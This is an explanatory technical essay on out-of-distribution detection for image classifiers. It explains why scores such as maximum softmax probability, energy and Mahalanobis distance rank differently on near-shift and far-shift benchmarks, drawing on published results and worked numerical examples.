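# Why novelty detectors change rank between near-shift and far-shift benchmarks

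## Near and far shifts, and what each detector measures

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle, for example, will give one of those ten names to a photograph of an apple. Novelty detection, which most researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is meant to catch such inputs. A novelty detector scores how unlike the training data each input is, and the system withholds its answer or passes the case to a person when the score is too high. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), while OOD inputs come from another distribution, which in most benchmarks means from classes absent in training.

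A classifier's stated confidence can rank inputs by familiarity even where it means little as a probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. But they also found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones that the network classifies correctly.

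Researchers have since proposed dozens of other scores. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, ran about 40 methods on common benchmarks and found no consistent winner. One reason is that some scores do well when the new data look nothing like the training data but fall behind when the two are similar, while others do the reverse. To explain this, we need to define similarity and know what each score measures.

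### Features, logits and a threshold

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide a classifier into two stages. All the layers except the last turn the image into a list of numbers, the features. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits. In the ResNet-18, a small standard image network, that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, trained on ten classes, the features are a vector f of 512 numbers and the logits are ten numbers z₁ to z₁₀. With n classes, the softmax function then converts logits into probabilities that sum to one:

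pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

A novelty detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and labels the input OOD if S(x) is at or above a threshold λ, and ID otherwise. Sun and colleagues set λ in the usual way, using only ID data, so that the detector accepts a high share of that data, typically 95%. This fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, but how many novel inputs the detector misses depends on which ones it receives. The same rule can control an agent, letting it act when the score is below λ and making it ask or stop otherwise.

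Logit-based scores use the output of the last layer, and feature-based scores use its input. If that layer maps 512 features linearly to ten logits, the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. An input can therefore have very unusual features but ordinary logits.

### Near, far, semantic, covariate

The standard test cases come from three collections of small colour images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including airplane, cat, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has a hundred other classes, from flowers to household devices. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) uses these collections to contrast near and far shifts. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images are a near shift because they also show everyday objects and animals. House numbers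 are a far shift from both CIFAR sets. The convention is to name the ID set first, as in "CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10".

Near shifts are usually harder. Fort and colleagues reported that the best AUROC at the time was about 99% for the far shift from CIFAR-100 to SVHN, and about 85% for the near shift from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (AUROC, defined below, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect detection). They raised the near figure to 96% with a large pretrained network. They also reached 96% when they tried the near task themselves, in a version made easier for people by requiring them to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) argue that near shifts are also more common in practice. They note that a diagnostic system will often meet patients with unusual combinations of diseases, but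 seldom a completely broken sensor.

Test data can differ from training data in two ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as independent axes. A semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, as when a driving system encounters a bicycle for the first time. A covariate shift is a change in how known things look, as when the same system is used at night. The usual definitions of near and far combine the axes. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near sets as having only a semantic shift and far sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction.

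In version 1.5, the near sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small object photographs. The far sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), close-ups of textures (Textures) and scenes (Places365). Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 scene images whose content overlapped with the known classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of one older collection, so they differ very little in style. *MahaVar* (2026) still uses this grouping.

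Because far sets differ in style as well as content, a detector can score well on them by responding to style alone. Yet a change in style often shouldn't count as novelty. A blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and the classifier should try to name it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding corrupted, restyled and re-collected images of known classes to the ID side of their ImageNet-1K benchmark, which has a thousand classes of larger photographs. The near-shift AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. Some of the sensitivity that raises scores on far sets probably also causes false alarms on known classes when their style changes.

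Nearness is also a matter of degree, and a single dataset can mix near and far classes. Winkens and colleagues measure nearness with confusion log probability. They train five classifiers on the ID and OOD classes together, show them held-out OOD images, and take the logarithm of the average probability that the classifiers assign to the ID classes. A high value means that even networks trained on the new classes confuse them with the old ones. CIFAR-100, the standard near set for CIFAR-10, is uneven by this measure. Leopards resemble the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, but oak trees and oranges resemble nothing in it. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) splits CIFAR-100 into ten groups by how close the class names are to the CIFAR-10 names in a standard set of word vectors, and finds that images from the groups with closer names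 tend to be harder to detect.

Zhang and colleagues found label meanings too ambiguous for sorting ImageNet-1K's OOD sets, since a thousand varied classes leave little that is clearly far from all of them. They grouped the sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The "near" sets on ImageNet are therefore the ones that were harder for those detectors, which partly explains the lower results on them. The grouping does not determine which detector ranks first within each group.

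### Five scores

The formulas below all give novelty scores, so that higher means less familiar. Many papers print them with the opposite sign.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. Its novelty score is

1 − maxᵢ pᵢ

and the question behind it is whether one known class stands out from the rest. Only the gaps between logits matter. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and of (12, 11, 10) both give a top probability of 0.67, although the evidence for every class is much stronger in the second case. With many similar classes the score runs into a further difficulty, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, describe: a familiar object can resemble several known classes at once, the probability spreads across them, and the detector flags the image although only its exact label is in doubt.

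Their remedy is the maximum logit, with novelty score

−maxᵢ zᵢ

It measures the strength of the evidence for the best class, regardless of the evidence for the other classes. The change raised AUROC by 0.14 points on a small CIFAR-10 test. For a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, pool the evidence for all known classes. In its simplest form their energy score, whose name comes from statistical physics, is

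E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

For far shifts, a detector needs to measure the total evidence for all the classes the network knows. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the energy E and the maximum logit are related by log(maxᵢ pᵢ) = E + maxᵢ zᵢ. A familiar input tends to have low energy and a high maximum logit, so the two partly cancel in this sum, and MSP loses information that either score alone would keep. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network gave a CIFAR-10 image a top probability of 1.0 and a house number 0.99. These probabilities barely distinguish the two images, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

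Mahalanobis distance works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class in the training data. They then compute a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how far training features typically scatter around their own class mean, averaged over all classes. The novelty score is

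minᵢ (f − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μᵢ)

Mahalanobis distance is the squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, with the squared deviation in each direction divided by the variance in that direction. A deviation of a given size therefore counts for more in directions where the training features vary less. The distance measures how far the features lie from where those of a known class usually lie. Lee and colleagues' full method also perturbs the input slightly and combines distances from several layers, so "Mahalanobis" in a results table can refer to more than one detector. *OpenOOD v1.5* lists the single-layer and multi-layer versions separately. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) subtracts a second distance that ignores class labels, which gives relative Mahalanobis distance.

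The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds as having the same shape. Sun and colleagues tested feature vectors for normality and rejected it. Their alternative is k-nearest-neighbour distance (KNN), which drops the assumption. They scale every feature vector to length one, u = f/‖f‖, and use the distance to the k-th closest training vector:

‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

The nearest-neighbor detector checks whether at least k training images have features that point in nearly the same direction as the test image's, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. The features must be scaled to unit length, because the raw features of an ordinary classifier gave poor results. This scaling discards the length of the feature vector, which Mahalanobis distance keeps.

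Li and colleagues describe logit-based scores as measuring the network's uncertainty over the known labels, and feature-based scores as measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Neither quite measures whether the input came from a different distribution. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane shares a feature that separates the two classes.

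### Two inputs on which the scores disagree

A made-up classifier with two features and three classes shows how the families come apart. Suppose the mean features are (2, 0) for cats, (−2, 0) for dogs and (0, 2) for trucks. Within each class the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. If each class is Gaussian and equally common, the best possible classifier has these logits:

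cat = 2f₁ − 2, dog = −2f₁ − 2, truck = 8f₂ − 8

Now take an input P with features (0, 0), exactly between cats and dogs, and an input Q with features (2, −3).

| Input | Features | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Top probability | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (−2, −2, −8) | 0.50 | 4 |
| Q | (2, −3) | (2, −6, −32) | 0.9997 | 36 |

The nearest class mean to Q is the cat mean. Q matches it on the first feature and is off by 3 on the second, so the squared distance is 0²/1 + 3²/0.25 = 36, which puts Q six standard deviations away. But the cat and dog logits do not depend on the second feature, and the truck logit falls as that feature falls, so the top probability is almost 1. Maximum logit and energy also fail, because a cat at the class mean has the same top logit of 2 and nearly the same energy.

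A Mahalanobis threshold of 6, which accepts at least 95% of ID inputs in this setting, accepts P and rejects Q. Hardly any ID input has a top probability as low as 0.50, so an MSP threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs rejects P and accepts Q.

If P is a cat in a bad photograph, MSP has raised a false alarm. If P is a fox, MSP has detected a new animal that Mahalanobis distance missed, and if Q is a house number, Mahalanobis distance has detected a new kind of image that MSP missed. Real near-shift inputs may not fall as neatly between two classes as P does.

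### AUROC and FPR@95

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. If three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

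A working system needs a threshold, and AUROC can overstate how well a detector performs at that threshold. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lee and colleagues tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the novel data. The AUROC was 89.9%, but at the 95% threshold the detector accepted about two thirds of the house numbers.

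That definition counts ID inputs as the positive class, as do Lee, Liu, Sun and their colleagues and the first version of OpenOOD. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive instead, so FPR@95 becomes the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. FPR@95 values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

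The two measures can rank the same pair of detectors differently. On a CIFAR-10 network tested against house numbers, Liu and colleagues report that replacing MSP with energy cut the share of house numbers let through from 48.5% to 35.6%, but also lowered AUROC slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%. Detector rankings on two benchmarks therefore have to be compared using the same measure.

### What counts as a reversal

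A reversal occurs when one detector beats another on far shifts but loses to it on near shifts. In Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageNet-1K, nearest-neighbour distance beat MSP on the far sets, with an AUROC of 90.2% against 85.2%, but lost to it on the near sets, with 71.1% against 76.0%.

Nearly all detectors do worse on near shifts than on far ones, so a drop in performance does not by itself change their ranking. If detector A leads detector B on far sets, the order flips only when A's drop exceeds B's by more than that lead. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that detection performance on a CIFAR-10 network dropped by 10.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 10.6% for ODIN, a refinement of MSP, when the novel images came from CIFAR-100 instead of SVHN. Drops this similar will rarely change the order. In the ImageNet example, nearest-neighbour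 distance fell by 19.1 points and MSP by 9.2, a difference of 9.9, which was enough to overturn a lead of 5. Plain Mahalanobis distance fell by 18.8 points on the same benchmark, but it was already behind MSP on the far sets and stayed behind on the near ones.

The drop from far to near sets has exceptions. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, MSP reached 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far sets, and energy also did slightly better on the near sets.

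A small flip may only reflect variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10, MSP led energy by 0.45 points on the near sets and trailed it by 0.48 on the far sets, which meets the definition of a flip. But the standard deviations of those four averages across three training runs ranged from 0.25 to 0.92 points, so another set of runs could easily remove the flip. The near and far results also have to come from the same trained network, because a different network produces different features and logits, which can change the detectors' order by itself.

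## Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR: good against house numbers, weak against similar objects

Mahalanobis distance became known for its results on far shifts. In 2018, Lee and colleagues tested it on house numbers, scenes (LSUN) and shrunken object photographs (TinyImageNet), and it had a higher AUROC than MSP every time. Three years later, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, by Ren, Fort and colleagues, tested it on data that resemble the training data. On networks trained from scratch, it did worse than MSP every time. But the two groups used different networks, and the 2018 detector did much more than measure one distance.

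### The 2018 detector

Lee and colleagues derived the distance from the classifier itself. If each class really is a Gaussian cloud with the shared covariance matrix Σ, the log-probability of features f under class i is, apart from a constant,

μᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ f − ½ μᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ μᵢ − ½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns these values into class probabilities. The remaining terms form a linear function of f, which is also what the last layer of a network computes. Lee and colleagues took this as a reason to expect roughly Gaussian features in any trained classifier. Mahalanobis distance keeps the cancelled term that MSP leaves out, which is why input Q in the earlier example had a large distance and a top probability of almost 1.

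The full detector adds two steps. First, it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that shortens the distance, which in these tests pushed the scores of ID and OOD images further apart. Second, it measures the distance at several layers and adds the results using learned weights. The results below are for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. The last column uses a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

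| Score | AUROC | House numbers caught |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.88% | 32.47% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.92% | 54.51% |
| … with perturbed inputs | 98.30% | 92.26% |
| … with several layers | 98.37% | 91.45% |
| … with both | 99.14% | 96.42% |

The plain distance accounts for 4.0 of the 9.3 points by which the full detector beats MSP. The other 5.3 points depend on the perturbation size and the layer weights, which Lee and colleagues chose using a validation set that included images from the OOD dataset they tested on. A detector in use would not have such images.

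They also tuned the detector without OOD images, using adversarial images instead, which are known images altered slightly to fool the classifier. Against house numbers, the full detector's AUROC fell from 99.1% to 95.5% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 98.4% to 84.4% for the CIFAR-100 network. Both figures were still higher than MSP's, which was 79.5% on CIFAR-100. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tuned the detector for a CIFAR-100 ResNet on house numbers and tested it on scenes. Its AUROC was 43.4%, which is worse than guessing. When they tuned it on scenes, it reached 98.2%.

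Tuning also makes it harder to interpret one result that seems to contradict the reversal. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts TinyImageNet as a near set for CIFAR-10, and the full detector reached 99.5% on it. But Lee and colleagues had tuned the detector on TinyImageNet images. They also report that on TinyImageNet and LSUN, the distance at earlier layers often separated the images better than at the last layer. Earlier layers respond more to texture and other fine detail than to what an image shows, so the detector may have picked up traces left by shrinking the images to CIFAR size.

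For a comparison with later work, the fairest far-shift figure is therefore the plain one, 93.92% against 89.88% for MSP.

### Against similar objects

Ren and colleagues used this plain version, which uses only the last layer, without perturbation or tuning. For the image tests, they trained a Wide ResNet. For a third test, they trained a small convolutional network to sort 250-letter stretches of DNA into ten classes of bacteria, then tested it on DNA from 60 other classes.

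| Training data | Novel data | Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.27% |
| Ten classes of bacteria | 60 other classes | 53.10% | 66.53% |

Of the three losses, the 5.2 points on CIFAR-100 are the clearest evidence on images. The 0.8-point gap on CIFAR-10 is small enough that another training run might remove it. The DNA result is large but depends on when training stops. After 50,000 steps, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 66.19%, almost as high as MSP's at the end of training. By step 500,000, test accuracy had risen from 82.20% to 85.71%, but the AUROC had fallen to 53.10%. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a larger pretrained network on the DNA data, the AUROC also fell, from an early peak of 77.49% to 55.87% at the end.

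The paper's main tables contain only near shifts, so the far-shift result comes from Lee and colleagues. With CIFAR-10 as training data, Mahalanobis distance led MSP by 4.0 points against house numbers on a ResNet, but trailed it by 0.8 points against CIFAR-100 on a Wide ResNet. Because the networks differ, they could in principle have caused the reversal instead of the shifts. An explanation of why Mahalanobis distance performs poorly on near shifts would make that less likely.

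### A sum over directions

Ren and colleagues looked for the cause by splitting the distance into parts. The covariance matrix Σ has a set of eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in feature space along which the training features are uncorrelated. Write λ_d for the variance along direction d, and l_d for how far an input lies from the class mean along it. With D directions in total, the squared distance is

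l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_D²/λ_D

Dividing by the variance makes each term average about 1 for an ID input, however much the features vary in that direction. A direction in which the training features hardly vary therefore counts as much as one that separates trucks from cats.

In the test of CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the roughly 120 directions with the most variance had clearly larger Mahalanobis distance terms for novel images than for old ones. In the remaining directions, the averages for the two groups were about the same.

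Those remaining terms vary at random from image to image, and with hundreds of them the variation is large enough to change the order of the scores. AUROC depends only on that order, so it would be unaffected if the terms added the same amount to every image's score. Ren and colleagues showed the size of the effect in a simulation with two classes of points in 1,024 dimensions. The classes had means of −1 and +1 in the first dimension, did not differ in the other 1,023, and had a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. The novel points had means of −3 and +3 in the first dimension.

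Detection would be easy using the first dimension alone, because a typical novel point lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. This adds 8² = 64 to its squared distance. But the full squared distance sums 1,024 terms, each with a variance of about 2 for an ID point, so the sum has a standard deviation of about √2048 ≈ 45. A shift of 64 therefore leaves a lot of overlap between ID and novel points. If we treat both sums as roughly Gaussian, the AUROC should be about 83%, and Ren and colleagues measured 83.13%.

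To test whether the same thing explains the loss on real images, they computed the distance from only the widest directions, a variant Kamoi and Kobayashi had proposed as partial Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose as they added directions, peaked at 79.72% with 76 of them, and fell to about 75% with all of them. When they instead removed the widest directions, the AUROC fell as they removed more. Because 76 was the best of all the values they tried on the test data, a real detector would probably do a little worse. Still, dropping the narrow directions closes most of the gap to MSP, so noise in those directions is likely the main cause of the loss.

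The meaning of these directions is less certain. Ren and colleagues conjecture that the wide ones carry features that distinguish classes, and the narrow ones features common to old and new images. Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, cancels the common part by subtraction.

### Why narrow directions help against house numbers

Kamoi and Kobayashi had found evidence the year before that a detector should keep the narrow directions for far shifts. They repeated Lee and colleagues' test of a CIFAR-10 ResNet on house numbers, using different parts of its 512-dimensional feature space. The nine widest directions, which account for about 70% of the variance, gave an AUROC of 88.09%, which is below MSP. The other 503 gave 94.05%, slightly more than the 93.92% of the full distance.

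Those 503 directions are nearly useless for classification. A simple classifier that used only directions 10 to 512 named the right class 20.5% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. With only the first nine directions it reached 94.1%, as good as with all of them. (For this check Kamoi and Kobayashi computed the directions without subtracting class means, so they are not exactly the same ones.)

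The narrow directions help because the features of house numbers scatter more widely than those of CIFAR-10 images even along these directions. The excess in each direction can be small. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the average term in each of 503 directions. The sum then increases by about 50, while its standard deviation, if the directions are independent, is about √1006 ≈ 32. The increase grows in proportion to the number of directions, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. Hundreds of directions can therefore together give a strong signal on a far shift, even if they add only noise on a near one.

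Kamoi and Kobayashi observed this extra scatter but did not explain why a network produces it. Their nine wide directions and Ren and colleagues' 120 come from networks trained to distinguish different numbers of classes. Ten class means span at most nine directions and a hundred span at most 99, so a CIFAR-100 network may need more directions for classification.

A second experiment fits the same explanation. Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the separate Gaussians for each class with one Gaussian fitted to all the training features, and measured each image's distance from the centre. This score ignores class labels, yet it also reached 93.92% against house numbers. Ren and colleagues tried it on near shifts.

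| Training data | Novel data | With class means | Without class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.92% | 93.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 83.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 52.88% |

The first row comes from a ResNet and the other two from a Wide ResNet, so small differences between the rows mean little. But using class labels raised the score by 22 points on the hardest near shift, while making no difference on the far shift. On house numbers, the detector seems to have measured how unusual an image was in general, with almost no use of what the network had learned about the classes.

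### One method on both kinds of shift

Earlier in 2021, Techapanurak and Okatani ran near and far tests with one method and one architecture, a 50-layer ResNet, in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) cites them for the finding that Mahalanobis distance performs well only on inputs far from the training distribution. That is close to Techapanurak and Okatani's own summary, but their detailed results are more mixed.

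The far test used five datasets: dog breeds, plant seedlings, food, birds and cars. A network was trained on each dataset and tested on images from the other four, which makes 20 pairs. The four near tests, one on dogs, one on cats and two on food, each held out some classes of a single dataset, for example training on 20 dog breeds and testing on five others. All the tests were run twice, once with networks trained from scratch and once with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned.

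Their Mahalanobis detector combined several layers without tuning on OOD images or perturbing inputs. One version weighted all layers equally, and the other learned the weights from adversarial images. Averaging their AUROC figures gives the following.

| Training | Novel images | MSP | Mahalanobis, equal weights | Mahalanobis, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Other datasets | 68.9% | 81.6% | 59.2% |
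| From scratch | Held-out classes | 70.7% | 49.8% | 50.9% |
| Fine-tuned | Other datasets | 94.5% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Held-out classes | 82.4% | 66.8% | 59.2% |

The results strongly support the claim that Mahalanobis distance is weak on near-shift benchmarks. Both versions scored below MSP in all eight comparisons, and without pretraining they did no better than chance on average.

With equal weights, Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 16 of the 20 far-shift pairs when networks were trained from scratch and on 14 of the 20 after fine-tuning. But more than half of its average lead after fine-tuning comes from a single pair, in which a network trained on food was shown plant seedlings. Mahalanobis distance scored 97.5% on that pair and MSP scored 54.3%. With learned weights and no pretraining, Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP even on far inputs.

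The near and far results also came from different trained networks. The closest match is food, where one network learned all 101 dishes for the far test and others learned about half of them for the near tests. After fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance with equal weights averaged 95.0% on the other datasets in the far test, against 83.2% for MSP. In a near test, where a network trained on 46 dishes was tested on the 47 held-out ones, it scored 61.9% against 84.6% for MSP. The ranking did not reverse for networks trained from scratch, where MSP scored higher on both tests.

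A third test concerned known classes whose appearance had changed. Techapanurak and Okatani averaged a detector's score over a batch of images and used the average to predict the classifier's error rate. On blurred and otherwise corrupted ImageNet images, predictions based on MSP were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.1 for those based on equally weighted Mahalanobis distance. An image can be far from the training data and still be easy to classify. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP in one such test, on office objects photographed with different cameras, but only with a pretrained network. Techapanurak and Okatani thought this was probably a coincidence, since the scores scattered widely around the trend.

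Two earlier studies had also compared detectors on more than one kind of shift. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) compared last-layer Mahalanobis distance with five other detectors on tasks of increasing difficulty. They concluded that temperature scaling and input perturbation, the two parts of ODIN, worked best on large datasets. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) separated new classes from new styles using DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other pictures of the same kinds of object. They found that the two shifts differ considerably in difficulty. According to Techapanurak and Okatani's summary, new classes were hardest to detect in a familiar style and easiest in a new one. By late 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*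 (2021) had reported the reversal across a range of training methods, most of which did better with Mahalanobis distance on far sets and worse on near ones.

Techapanurak and Okatani explain the pattern differently from Ren and colleagues. They think Gaussian clouds with a shared shape are a crude model of the training data, good enough when novel inputs land far from every cloud but too imprecise when they land close to one. Kamoi and Kobayashi also doubt the shared shape, because a trained classifier's features tend to spread outwards from the origin, and their angle largely determines the class. If the crude model were the main problem, a more flexible one should help a lot on near shifts. Ren and colleagues tried a small neural network that learns the density of the features without assuming that it is Gaussian. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 74.91% to 76.10%,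 which closed less than a quarter of the gap to MSP.

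## Relative Mahalanobis distance: how it works and what it misses

Plain Mahalanobis distance misses near shifts because hundreds of directions that have little to do with the classes add noise to it. A detector could drop those directions, but then the number to drop would have to be chosen. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* avoids that choice by taking the distance to the nearest class and subtracting a second distance, measured from the centre of all the training data.

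### The score as a likelihood ratio

The idea comes from earlier work by Ren and others on generative models, which learn how probable each input is. That probability alone was a poor guide to novelty, but dividing it by the probability from a model of the data's background gave a better one.

Ren and colleagues apply this to features by fitting two kinds of Gaussian. Each class i gets its own mean μᵢ and the shared covariance matrix Σ, as before. The background gets the mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀ of all the training features together. With D features, the log-density of a class Gaussian at features f is

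log gᵢ(f) = −½ (f − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μᵢ) − ½ log|Σ| − ½ D log 2π

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, which grows with the spread of the Gaussian. The background log-density, log g₀(f), has the same form with μ₀ and Σ₀. Write Mᵢ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to class i and M₀ for the squared distance to the background. Subtracting one log-density from the other and multiplying by −2 gives

−2 log (gᵢ(f) / g₀(f)) = Mᵢ − M₀ + log|Σ| − log|Σ₀|

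The determinant terms are the same for every input and every class, so they cannot change the order of the scores. Without them, the novelty score is

minᵢ (Mᵢ − M₀)

Suppose odd lighting makes a photograph's features improbable under every class. If it makes them equally improbable under the background Gaussian, the effect cancels out of the ratio and the score does not rise.

The whole procedure has five steps:

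1. Run the training data through the network and record the features and the class of each input.
2. Compute the mean of each class, and compute Σ from the deviations of all inputs from their own class mean.
3. Ignore the classes, and compute the mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀ of all the features.
4. For a new input, compute Mᵢ for every class and M₀ for the background.
5. Subtract M₀ from the smallest Mᵢ, and treat the input as novel if the result is at or above the threshold.

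Relative Mahalanobis distance needs no retraining, no OOD data and no tuning apart from the threshold. It adds only one mean and one covariance matrix to the plain Mahalanobis distance.

### An example with one useful dimension

Suppose a network has 101 features and two known classes. In one useful dimension, the class means are −3 and +3, and each class has variance 1. In that dimension, the variance of all the data together is 10, with 1 from the scatter within the classes and 9 from the distance between their means. In the other 100 dimensions, both classes have mean 0 and variance 1.

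A new kind of input lies at 0 in the useful dimension and looks ordinary in the rest. It is 3 away from both class means, so the useful dimension adds 9 to its plain distance, compared with 0 for a known input exactly at its class mean. The shared dimensions add about 100 to each input's distance, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. The difference between two inputs' shared parts therefore has a standard deviation of 20. This is more than twice the difference of 9 from the useful dimension, so plain distance ranks the new input above the known one only about 67% of the time.

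In the shared dimensions, the background Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the classes, so M₀ contains the same shared sum as Mᵢ and the subtraction removes it. The new input then scores 9 − 0 = 9, and the known input scores 0 − 3²/10 = −0.9. Known inputs scatter around their class mean in the useful dimension, but only about one in 8,000 would score as high as 9.

At +3, the density of the nearest class Gaussian is about 5 times that of the background Gaussian. At 0, the background density is about 28 times that of either class. The background Gaussian peaks at 0, where there is hardly any training data, because it fits a single Gaussian to two separate clusters. This poor fit is why the gap between the clusters counts as novel.

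Moving the known input by 3 in each of the 100 shared dimensions puts it three standard deviations off in all of them at once, which practically never happens to a known input. Plain distance rises by about 100 × 3² = 900, but the background distance rises by the same amount, so the relative score does not change.

| Input | Useful dimension | Shared dimensions | Plain distance | Relative score |
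|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | +3 | ordinary | about 100 | −0.9 |
| New, near shift | 0 | ordinary | about 109 | 9 |
| New, far shift | +3 | all moved by 3 | about 1,000 | −0.9 |

The lowest relative score any input can get in this example is −1, so the far-shifted input ranks among the most familiar inputs possible. The correction for near shifts can therefore hide a far shift that plain distance would catch at any sensible threshold.

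### Results on near shifts

In the simulation that Ren and colleagues used to show the weakness of plain distance, the relative score raised the AUROC from 83.13% to 100%. Their results on real data are below. CLINC contains written requests sorted by purpose, and its novel requests fit none of the known purposes. ViT (a vision transformer) and CLIP are large pretrained image networks, and BERT is a pretrained language model. For the DNA test, which is the one on bacteria, the researchers pretrained BERT on DNA sequences.

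| Network | Test | Plain | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Trained from scratch | DNA | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| ViT, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | – |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 71.40% | 81.83% | – |
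| BERT, not fine-tuned | DNA | 48.46% | 60.36% | – |
| BERT, not fine-tuned | CLINC | 75.48% | 91.98% | – |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 99.87% | 98.82% | 99.50% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | DNA | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

On the networks trained from scratch, the relative score beats MSP in all three comparisons that plain Mahalanobis distance lost. Its margin is less than a point in the two CIFAR comparisons, so it is safer to call it level with MSP on those near shifts. On CIFAR-100, the relative score also does slightly better than plain distance restricted to its best 76 directions, which reached 79.72%.

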